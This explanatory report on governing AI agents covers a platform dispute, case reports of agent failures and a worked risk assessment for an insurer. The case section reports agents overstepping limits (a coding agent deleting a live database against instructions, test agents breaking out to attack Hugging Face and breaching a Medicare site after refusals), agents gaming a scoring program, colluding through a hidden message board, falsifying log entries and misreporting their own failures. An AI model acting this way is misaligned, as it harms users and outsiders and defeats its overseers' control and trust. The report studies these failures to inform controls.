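Amazon said it had first asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* lists Amazon's main objections, which were that Meta had not sought permission, Muse did not identify itself, and Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a customer told it to. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in each request.

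Meta had described Muse's safeguards when it launched the agent. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's claim that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta says that Muse can use login details kept in secure storage without seeing them, runs in a secure virtual machine (a computer simulated by software), and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online.

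Meta's and Amazon's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Meta acknowledges that it stores login details but disputes that this exposes them. Its assurance about passwords doesn't address Amazon's concern about order histories, which Muse has to read if a customer asks it to reorder something. An independent test could establish whether the storage is secure, but not whether Muse needs Amazon's consent as well as the customer's.

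The Perplexity ruling may also help Meta less than it helped Perplexity. Comet's assistant works through a browser on the customer's own computer. If Muse's virtual machine runs on Meta's servers, Amazon could argue that Meta itself gains access. In late September, Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta and declined to comment on possible legal action.

The immediate effect on customers was probably small. Consumers rarely let agents buy things for them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, and Muse's users can still visit Amazon themselves. The dispute is better evidence of what a large platform can do than of harm it has already caused. Marro and Torr acknowledge that platforms already use defences against agents, and this block is an example.

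### How far a platform should be able to refuse

Platforms have good reasons to want some control over agents' access. A shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief using stolen login details will either let fraud through or block honest customers. An agent that misreads a page may order the wrong item, and the shop then has to handle the return. Hidden instructions on a seller's page can hijack an agent, as happened in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. Amazon argues that it needs to recognise agents to protect customers' data and the quality of its service. Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports that Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

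Agent makers reply that customers should be free to choose who or what helps them. Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. A customer may ask a friend to find a cheap kettle on Amazon, and it isn't obvious why software should need Amazon's consent to do the same. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

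They also suspect a commercial motive. Amazon earns money from advertisements, which an agent can ignore, and has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. If Amazon admits only that agent, customers who want automated help on the site have to use it. Each purchase then gives the agent more information about their preferences, which makes switching to another agent less attractive. The security concerns can be genuine even if the policy also protects Amazon's revenue.

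Amazon can answer that it follows its own rule, since its Buy for Me service, which purchases from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But the rule's effect on competition can depend on the seller's size. A small brand that opts out removes only its own products from Amazon's service, while Amazon's refusal removes a huge catalogue from a competitor's agent. Meta is asking for the kind of access to Amazon that it denied to rival assistants on WhatsApp.

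### What proof of identity and authority would settle

A common way to identify agents would resolve part of the dispute. A user-agent string isn't enough, because any program can send a false one. The identity standards now in development would let a shop verify who operates an agent. Proof of authority could also show that a particular customer has allowed the agent to buy one pushchair for up to $300 by Friday, but not to open past orders. The shop could then reject a request for a $900 pushchair and keep a record in case the customer complained. If one maker's agents behaved badly, the shop could block them and admit the rest.

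But identification also makes exclusion easier. Perplexity declined to label its assistant when the label would have allowed Amazon to block it. Agent makers are unlikely to identify their products reliably unless they get something in return. One option is a rule that a large platform may refuse an identified agent only for stated reasons that apply equally to the platform's own agents. Regulators could then examine those reasons. If Amazon still refused an agent that had proved its identity and authority and passed a security test, Amazon would find it harder to justify the refusal as protection against fraud.

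A technical standard cannot determine whether a shop has to serve agents, or who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing. Proof of authority also would not control what happens to information after an agent has read it. Even if Muse showed that a customer had allowed it to look up last year's orders, Amazon would still have to trust Meta to delete its copy of the order data.

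## Case reports of agents that failed in real systems

Courts and regulators have mostly had to decide which agents a platform must admit. Case reports describe what some agents did once they had access, or after they got past a refusal. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and often shows which control was missing.

Some of the agents failed while doing ordinary work for a user. Others failed in tests at the company that made them, without the safeguards that customers' agents have, so those failures are weaker evidence about ordinary deployments. Most of the best-known cases involve a single agent's mistake, and only a few are cascades.

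### Agents that deleted their users' data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

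In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could delete or archive, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox it started deleting messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there. Yue suspected the size of the inbox was the cause. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary, and she thought the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

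Both failures involved a single agent in ordinary use, so a standard for communication between agents would have made no difference. In both cases, the rule the agent broke existed only as a sentence in a conversation. Software could have enforced that rule even if a summary of the conversation left it out. Email services can let a program read messages without letting it delete them, and the harness can hold every deletion until the user clicks "approve".

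Yue's case also shows how little time a person monitoring an agent may have to stop it. She was an expert who was watching and noticed the fault at once, but her stop command was just another message to the misbehaving agent. A stop control therefore has to work outside the conversation. Lemkin's case shows the risk of relying on an agent's account of its own failure, since he would have lost the data for good if he had believed it.

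### A list that never existed

The AI Village agents that searched for an invented contact list were trying to organise a party. The four agents, running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had chosen to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the agent running o3, whose main job was to find a venue, invented a budget and a phone, and later a mailing list of 93 people.

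All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly corrected them. The agent running Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Another agent's version included three venues it had contacted. The agents stopped searching only when they accepted that the list had never existed.

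The harm was small. The agents ran for two hours a day, so each lost about eight hours, and 23 people still came to the event in June 2025. But the failure was a cascade, because the other agents based their work on one agent's error. The organisers suspect that the other agents accepted o3's statements without checking them and saved them to their memories as facts.

That would help explain why human corrections had so little effect. A correction in the group chat is one message, while the false claim may be in the notes that several agents read every time they resume work. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how, after an agent has summarised its notes enough times, only the conclusion remains and the next agent takes it as given. The notes here preserved a false claim, whereas in Yue's case a summary seems to have dropped a real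 instruction. The organisers don't know why some information persists and some doesn't. For example, the agent running Gemini made real artwork that never appeared in the group's slides, even after that agent had emailed an image to all the others.

One organisation ran all the agents, so it could have fixed this without a common standard, for example by letting a person's correction overwrite every agent's memory. The agents' mistakes could also reach outsiders. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that in a later project, four agents running Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the intended recipients never received them.

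### Hundreds of agents in one attack

The largest documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

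OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

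The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they misunderstood how their work would be scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could produce the required answers, but they had wrongly concluded from a published description of the test that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. An early agent told a newcomer this as fact, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others to look for a way around the nonexistent check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

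This was a cascading failure, like the one in the network where a coordinator's mistake reaches many workers. During its active periods, the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

Correcting the false belief might have prevented this attack, but it would not have fixed the more serious problem that agents ignored limits they had recognised. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway because it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part. The agents in AI Village also acted on a false claim, but they wasted their own time without knowingly ignoring such limits.

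The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Its report gives this sequence:

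| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages. An internal team notices this and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a cyber test, but the on-call team advises that stopping the test is not necessary. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline and adds protections. |
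| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack. It informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |

The monitoring tools raised alerts and staff investigated them, but the company did not act promptly to stop the activity. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not grasp its importance, although others in the company had seen agents using one in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Meaningful oversight requires that the people with the authority to act also have the relevant information, and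 here the two seem to have been in different parts of the company.

OpenAI's containment came a week too late to end the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, then removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. Activity on the message board had also begun to fall on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of useful results and to many agents' runs ending, including those of the main coordinators. An ordinary time limit on tests therefore partly served as a safety control.

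That limit did not remove the material the agents had already left in shared storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. A company that shuts down misbehaving agents also has to clean up the files and accounts that later agents will use.

Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure to realize that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An agreed channel for comparing evidence might have helped, because the match became clear once the two companies exchanged details. A common system for identifying agents would probably not have helped much, because agents acting through other people's accounts have no reason to present their own credentials.

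A standard for proving authority could have helped Hugging Face respond to the incident. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the suppliers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to a freely available model on its own computers. If incident responders had verified credentials, suppliers could lift the filters only for them.

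### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The account of the attack therefore has independent support, but the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

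METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including permission to run the models involved and to interview staff.

Even complete records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that in about 7% of them, agents had successfully falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. In their reasoning, the agents said they meant to deceive the scoring program, never people, but a human reviewer would have read the same false entries. This supports NIST's principle that agents' actions should go into a record the agents cannot alter.

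OpenAI says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the test did differ from ordinary use. The case shows what capable agents can do together without those safeguards, and that a test can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. It is much weaker evidence that a customer's agents would do the same.

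### Three months to reach the right people

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent's task, part of an internal test, was to research public spending on medicine. After the site refused some of its requests, the agent got in without permission and read aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. It also created a small test file on the server.

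A single agent did this, so it was not a cascade. The direct harm was minor too. The site holds no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, as Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report. What makes the case important is how long the news took to travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

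| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the site | 88 |
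| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The government's systems did not detect the Medicare breach, so nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI found the breach only by searching back through billions of past runs. It began that review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that unrelated attack, the breach might never have been discovered.

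OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an inbox for public reports of security problems, and the agency's staff checked that inbox once a day.

This failure occurred between organisations with no common rules, which Reid and colleagues call an open environment. OpenAI had no agreement with Services Australia that set a deadline or named a contact. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies alone currently decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

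A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. But the breach would already have been almost two months old, since such a deadline starts only when somebody notices. Detecting breaches sooner requires better monitoring by the developer, the website owner, or both. The government caused the nine-day delay before the news reached national officials, and a staffed contact point could have prevented most of it.

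On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that this recommendation creates no new duty and sets no start date, although some news reports described its acceptance as the introduction of mandatory reporting. Legislation on AI safety is due in 2027.

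The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first think about enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws may be hard to apply if they require intent, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to enter the site. An offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid that difficulty because guilt would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

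### Ordinary use, tests and cascades

| Case | Setting | Agents at fault | Cascade? | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ordinary use | One | No | Permissions that software enforces |
| OpenClaw | Ordinary use | One | No | Approval and a stop control outside the conversation |
| AI Village | Public experiment | Four | Yes | A way to correct every agent's memory |
| Hugging Face | Developer's test | About 700 | Yes | Effective isolation, and authority to stop the test at the first alert |
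| Medicare portal | Developer's test | One | No | Monitoring, and a duty to report to other organisations |

None of the five cases is a cascade among agents doing a company's everyday work. This agrees with what companies told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026, when few had deliberately connected their agents. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such cascades don't happen, because a company whose own agents misled one another could usually correct the accounts without telling anyone.

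Missing standards between organisations mattered most in the two cases from OpenAI's tests. In the other three, one person or organisation could have prevented the failure with measures that already existed. Lock-in played no visible part in any of the five, which is unsurprising because incident reports don't cover customers who wanted to change suppliers but couldn't.

### The flash crash of 2010

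Few cascades among AI agents have been documented, so researchers often study older automated systems. For example, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. A joint report by the two main US market regulators traced the fall to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time.

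High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The programs read the volume correctly, but it had become a misleading sign of demand because much of it was the same contracts changing hands.

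An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that contributed to it.

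The crash shows that programs can cause serious disruption even when each follows its instructions, as thousands of shopping agents might if they all reacted to one insurer's price cut. Agents built on language models look safer than the trading programs because they take seconds or minutes to act, which gives people more time to react, and because most of them do not share a single fast-moving signal such as a share price. They look more dangerous because no institution can stop every agent on the open web at once, as the futures exchange could stop everyone trading on it. Their actions can also be harder to reverse. The exchanges could cancel bad trades the same day, but an email cannot be taken back after a stranger has read it.

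### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It made the computers crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

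Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Computers that crash on startup often can't download a repair, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Some companies took days to recover.

Every computer that failed in the outage received the same fault from the same supplier, and none infected another. The outage therefore resembles a model monoculture more closely than a cascade. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines failed, but many people depended on the organisations that owned them.

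A faulty update to a widely used model would probably be harder to detect, though. The crashed computers showed a blue error screen, so everybody knew within minutes that something was wrong. A model that had become slightly worse at reading invoices would make plausible mistakes in some cases and get the rest right, so companies might take weeks to notice. The repair could be much faster, because most companies use models that run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can restore the old version for everyone at once. Restoring it could not reverse the payments that agents had made while using the faulty version.

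A gradual release would limit the damage in both situations. If a supplier gives an update to 1% of customers first and waits a day, an immediately obvious fault will affect only those customers. A day may be too short to reveal a subtle fault, so the supplier would need to compare the agents' results with earlier ones before releasing the update more widely.

### What incident counts measure

Stanford University's annual AI Index reports 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mainly from news stories. They cover incidents involving all kinds of AI, including deepfake scams and wrongful arrests based on face recognition, so they are not counts of agent failures.

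Greater use of AI may explain some or all of the rise of about 55%. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, but rose by about 29% if they used it only 20% more. The number of reports also depends on how many journalists look for such stories and how many people know the database exists.

A chatbot's wrong answer to one customer and an attack by 700 agents may each count as one incident, even though the harm differs greatly. Late disclosure also makes counts incomplete. A count of June 2026 incidents made at the end of that summer would have missed the Medicare breach, which did not become public until late September.

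Discoveries also come in clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed intrusions by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. These disclosures raised the number of known incidents in 2026, but at least some of the events were older. Years in which companies search hard for past failures will therefore look worse.

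Contained failures are the least likely to become public. If a travel manager cancels a wrong ticket before the airline charges for it, no outsider hears of it, and the company has no duty to report it and some reason to keep quiet. The agents' message board of May 2026 would probably have stayed internal to OpenAI if Hugging Face had not detected the attack in July. The Replit and OpenClaw cases became famous because the people affected had large audiences and chose to tell them. A less prominent customer might have complained only to the supplier.

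Because some failures go unreported, the true number is certainly higher than the published one. But the published cases are also worse than typical failures, because controls stopped most of the others early or the harm was too small to interest anyone. A company that studied only published incidents would learn how controls fail but almost nothing about how often they work.

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, and reporting promptly gives them some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for agents would collect the failures that a reviewer or a spending limit stopped in time, but it would not produce a failure rate unless companies also reported how many tasks their agents had completed.

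## How the risks of a deployment are assessed

Without a failure rate for deployments like its own, a company that wants to use agents has to work out for itself what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, divides this work into three phases. As Reid and colleagues explain in their 2025 study, identification means finding what could happen, analysis means determining what people can measure about its likelihood and impact, and evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Their study covers only the first two, because evaluation depends on the company's business and on how much risk it is willing to take.

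### A causal model of failure

Reid and colleagues (2026) use a causal model to organise the search for failures and controls. A *risk factor* is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely, such as free-text handoffs. A deployment can have several risk factors and still work well. A *failure mode* is a specific way the system can fail, such as one agent accepting another's wrong figure. A *consequence* is the harm that follows if nobody contains the failure.

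The model sorts controls by where they act, into what Reid and colleagues call prevention controls, recovery controls, foundational controls and assurance activities. In a restaurant kitchen, storing oil away from the flames is a prevention control because it helps prevent a fire, and a sprinkler is a recovery control because it limits the damage. The water main is a foundational control because it supplies the sprinkler, and an inspector's test of whether the sprinkler works is an assurance activity. For agents, foundational controls include identities and logs.

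Sorting controls this way exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a long list. A company may have ten measures to prevent wrong payments but no way to cancel a wrong payment. It may also have a stop button that it has never tried.

### An insurer's claims system

Suppose an insurer wants agents to handle 1,000 household claims a day. Its first design has four agents, all on one supplier's platform:

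| Agent | Task | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads claim forms, photos and repair quotes | Type of damage and amount claimed |
| Coverage | Compares the claim with the policy | Whether the policy covers it, and up to what sum |
| Assessment | Proposes a payment | Amount and reasons |
| Payment | Pays the customer | Confirmation |

Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a task needs an agent. Paying a fixed sum to a known account doesn't need one, so the insurer replaces the payment agent with an ordinary program. That leaves three agents with two handoffs between them, and a third handoff from the assessment agent to the program. A person approves every payment above $2,000.

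The insurer governs all three agents, so their handoffs belong to the first governance tier. The link to the customer is different because the customer may have used their own agent to write the claim, and a document could contain hidden instructions. It therefore makes sense to assess the tier of each link separately. The insurer gives the intake agent no permission to approve claims or change policies, so a hijacked intake agent can pass on false information but can't pay anyone.

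### Three failures traced through the system

The intake agent misreads a $180 repair quote as $1,800. The coverage agent finds that the policy covers such damage up to $5,000, the assessment agent proposes $1,800, and the program pays. Both later agents do their tasks correctly, and nobody sees the payment because it is below $2,000.

If this happens to five claims a day and the average overpayment is $1,000, the insurer loses $5,000 a day. A final check against the customer's own documents that catches 80% of these errors would cut the loss to $1,000. If the program also waits a day before paying, and an overnight comparison with typical repair costs catches half of the remaining errors, the loss would fall to $500. Both figures assume that whatever caused the misreading doesn't also cause the checks to miss it.

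Assessors sometimes estimate the chance of an error in a multi-step task by multiplying the chance of an error at each step by the number of steps, as an industry leader interviewed for *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) did. For three steps that each fail 1% of the time, this gives 3%, which is almost exact. For 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time, it gives 100%, but the true figure is about 64%.

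The agent's errors could cost customers money as well as the insurer. If it read $1,800 as $180, the customer would bear the loss, so the insurer would have less reason to look for the error. Mohanty describes harm from agents as spreading across five levels: individuals, businesses, society, national security and relations between states. This system would mostly affect individuals and businesses, though a fault in a model that many insurers share could affect society.

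The insurer could become dependent on one supplier. After two years, the platform holds the agents' instructions and their memory of unusual claims in its own format. Then the supplier doubles its price, or an update makes the intake agent worse at reading handwriting. The insurer wants to switch suppliers but doesn't know how long that would take, and most of the staff who used to handle claims have left. So it pays the higher price or accepts the errors, and during an outage it can't pay any claims.

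*Overloaded reviewers.* About 300 claims a day exceed $2,000. If a careful review takes eight minutes, reviewing them all takes 40 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can handle 45 claims, so the insurer needs seven reviewers, but it has budgeted for four. After a storm, 3,000 claims might arrive in a day, and the insurer would need 20 reviewers. The assessor should therefore plan for storms as well as average days.

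| | Wrong figure | Dependence on a supplier | Overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | No check against the original documents | Instructions and memory in a supplier's format | More approvals than reviewers can handle |
| Prevention | Final check, preferably on another model | Own copies in a common format, and a contractual right to export | A limit on reviews per person, with agents pausing when the queue is full |
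| Recovery | One-day delay before payment | A second supplier, and staff who can pay urgent claims | Authority to stop agents and cancel payments |
| Assurance | Faults planted at handoffs | A trial move | Known errors among the approvals |

All of these controls depend on a log that links each figure to the page it came from, the agent that read it and the person who approved the payment.

Reid and colleagues do not prescribe a set of controls, because the same failure can justify different measures in different deployments. The insurer has to compare the remaining risk with its current risk. If staff who handle claims by hand already lose $800 a day to similar mistakes, an expected loss of $500 is acceptable. The insurer could reasonably let the agents handle claims up to $2,000 if the controls work as assumed. It should not add larger claims until it has seven reviewers and a plan for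 storms. Dependence on the supplier needn't delay the launch, but the insurer should keep its own copies from the first day, since they will be harder to obtain later.

### Adding a repair firm's agent

Now suppose the insurer joins an online marketplace for repairs, where building firms' agents offer quotes, book visits and send invoices. Its terms bind all participants, which puts these dealings in the second tier. A repair firm's agent reports a job as "completed" once the workers have left, but the insurer's assessment agent takes the word to mean the customer has accepted the work, and releases the money.

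A structured form would not prevent this, because one agent filled in the right field and the other read it. The marketplace would have to define the word. The firm also gains from early payment, so its agent might report a job as completed when it isn't. The insurer can ask for photos or the customer's confirmation, but it can't correct the firm's agent.

| Control | Insurer's own agents | Dealings with the repair firm's agent |
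|---|---|---|
| Limit what the insurer's agents may accept or spend | Insurer | Insurer |
| Require a person's approval for large commitments | Insurer | Insurer |
| Read the agent's logs | Insurer | Repair firm, unless the marketplace requires sharing |
| Change its instructions or model | Insurer | Repair firm |
| Define shared terms | Insurer | Marketplace |
| Test the agents together | Insurer | Marketplace, with both companies |
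| Reverse a commitment | Insurer, until the money leaves | Marketplace, through a cooling-off period or dispute process |

The insurer may not know which model the repair firm uses. If both firms use the same model, both agents may misread the same invoice.

The controls that remain with the insurer also need to work differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during a negotiation that lasts several days that it meant $10,000. It corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process to get out of the deal. An agent that deals with outsiders should therefore check its authority again just before it commits.

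If the insurer found repair firms on the open web instead, nobody could define the terms or enforce a cooling-off period, so the insurer would probably limit its own agent to collecting quotes for a person to choose from.

### Testing whether the controls work

The insurer's decision to deploy is based on assumed numbers, such as 80% for the share of errors that a final check catches. Tests can replace these assumptions with measurements, but each test covers only part of the system.

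*Staged trials* measure how often the whole system goes wrong as conditions become more realistic. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more of both as trust in the controls grows. The insurer could begin with old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. The agents could then propose payments on new claims while staff make the decisions, and later pay small claims themselves.

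A short trial can make agents look more reliable than they are. If the agents handle 300 claims without an error, their true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. At 1,000 claims a day, that rate would mean about ten errors. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one claim in 1,000 goes wrong, the insurer needs about 3,000 claims without an error. It should also run some claims several times, since the same agents can give different answers to the same claim.

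Trials can also measure the wrong thing. In their 2025 study, Reid and colleagues emphasize *validity*, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether its results match what happens in real use. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real work, comparison with a suitable baseline, and deliberate attacks by testers. If an agent does very well in simulations with clean scans but customers send blurred photos, the records of real work will show the difference.

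*Fault injection* tests whether the system stops an error from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it. Testers corrupt or delay a message between agents, remove an agent, or make two tools give contradictory answers. Suppose the insurer plants 200 wrong amounts in the intake agent's output. The next two agents flag 20 of them, and the final check catches 120 of the other 180. The remaining 60 reach the payment program.

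The system let through 30% of the errors, while the insurer had assumed 20%. The insurer's expected loss after the overnight comparison is therefore $750 a day, only slightly less than the $800 its staff lose now. The final check is the place to improve, because it caught only two thirds of the errors that reached it. The result holds only for errors like the planted ones, so testers should copy mistakes from the trials rather than invent obvious ones.

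To measure how well reviewers detect faults, the insurer mixes prepared claims containing known errors with real ones. It doesn't tell the reviewers which are which, and it makes sure that the program can't pay the prepared claims. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing the errors reviewers catch at their normal workload with those found in a careful, unhurried examination.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when they have plenty of time, but 30 of 50 on an ordinary day. The gap suggests that workload is the problem, so more training would probably help less than more reviewers. With only 50 errors, the measured ordinary detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Planting far more errors would make the estimate more precise but could distort it, because reviewers who meet an error every few minutes will look harder than usual. The insurer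 should also count how many good claims reviewers refuse, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

In a related test, reviewers use the records of a finished claim to reconstruct what happened, which evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The test measures whether the people who must use the logs can understand them. If reviewers take an hour to follow one claim, the logs will be of little use during an incident, even if they are complete.

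*Stop and rollback drills* measure how quickly people can halt the agents and what remains afterwards. The system handles about two claims a minute over an eight-hour day, so a stop that takes ten minutes lets about 20 more through. The drill should include any agents that the main ones have started, since these can keep running after the main ones stop. To test a rollback, the insurer restores the agents' files and memory to an earlier state and checks whether a planted false claim has disappeared. A rollback does not recover money, so the drill should also include cancelling payments during the one-day delay.

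The person on duty should run the drill, rather than the engineer who built the stop control. The drill also tests whether the person on duty knows how to use the control and feels free to use it without calling a manager first.

*A trial move to another supplier* measures lock-in. Reid and colleagues don't include such a test, but it would fit their category of assurance activities. The insurer exports its agents' instructions, memory and records, sets up the same system on a second platform, and runs 500 old claims through it. It records how many days of work the move takes, what it can't export, and how much accuracy falls. The insurer also tests whether reviewers catch the new system's mistakes.

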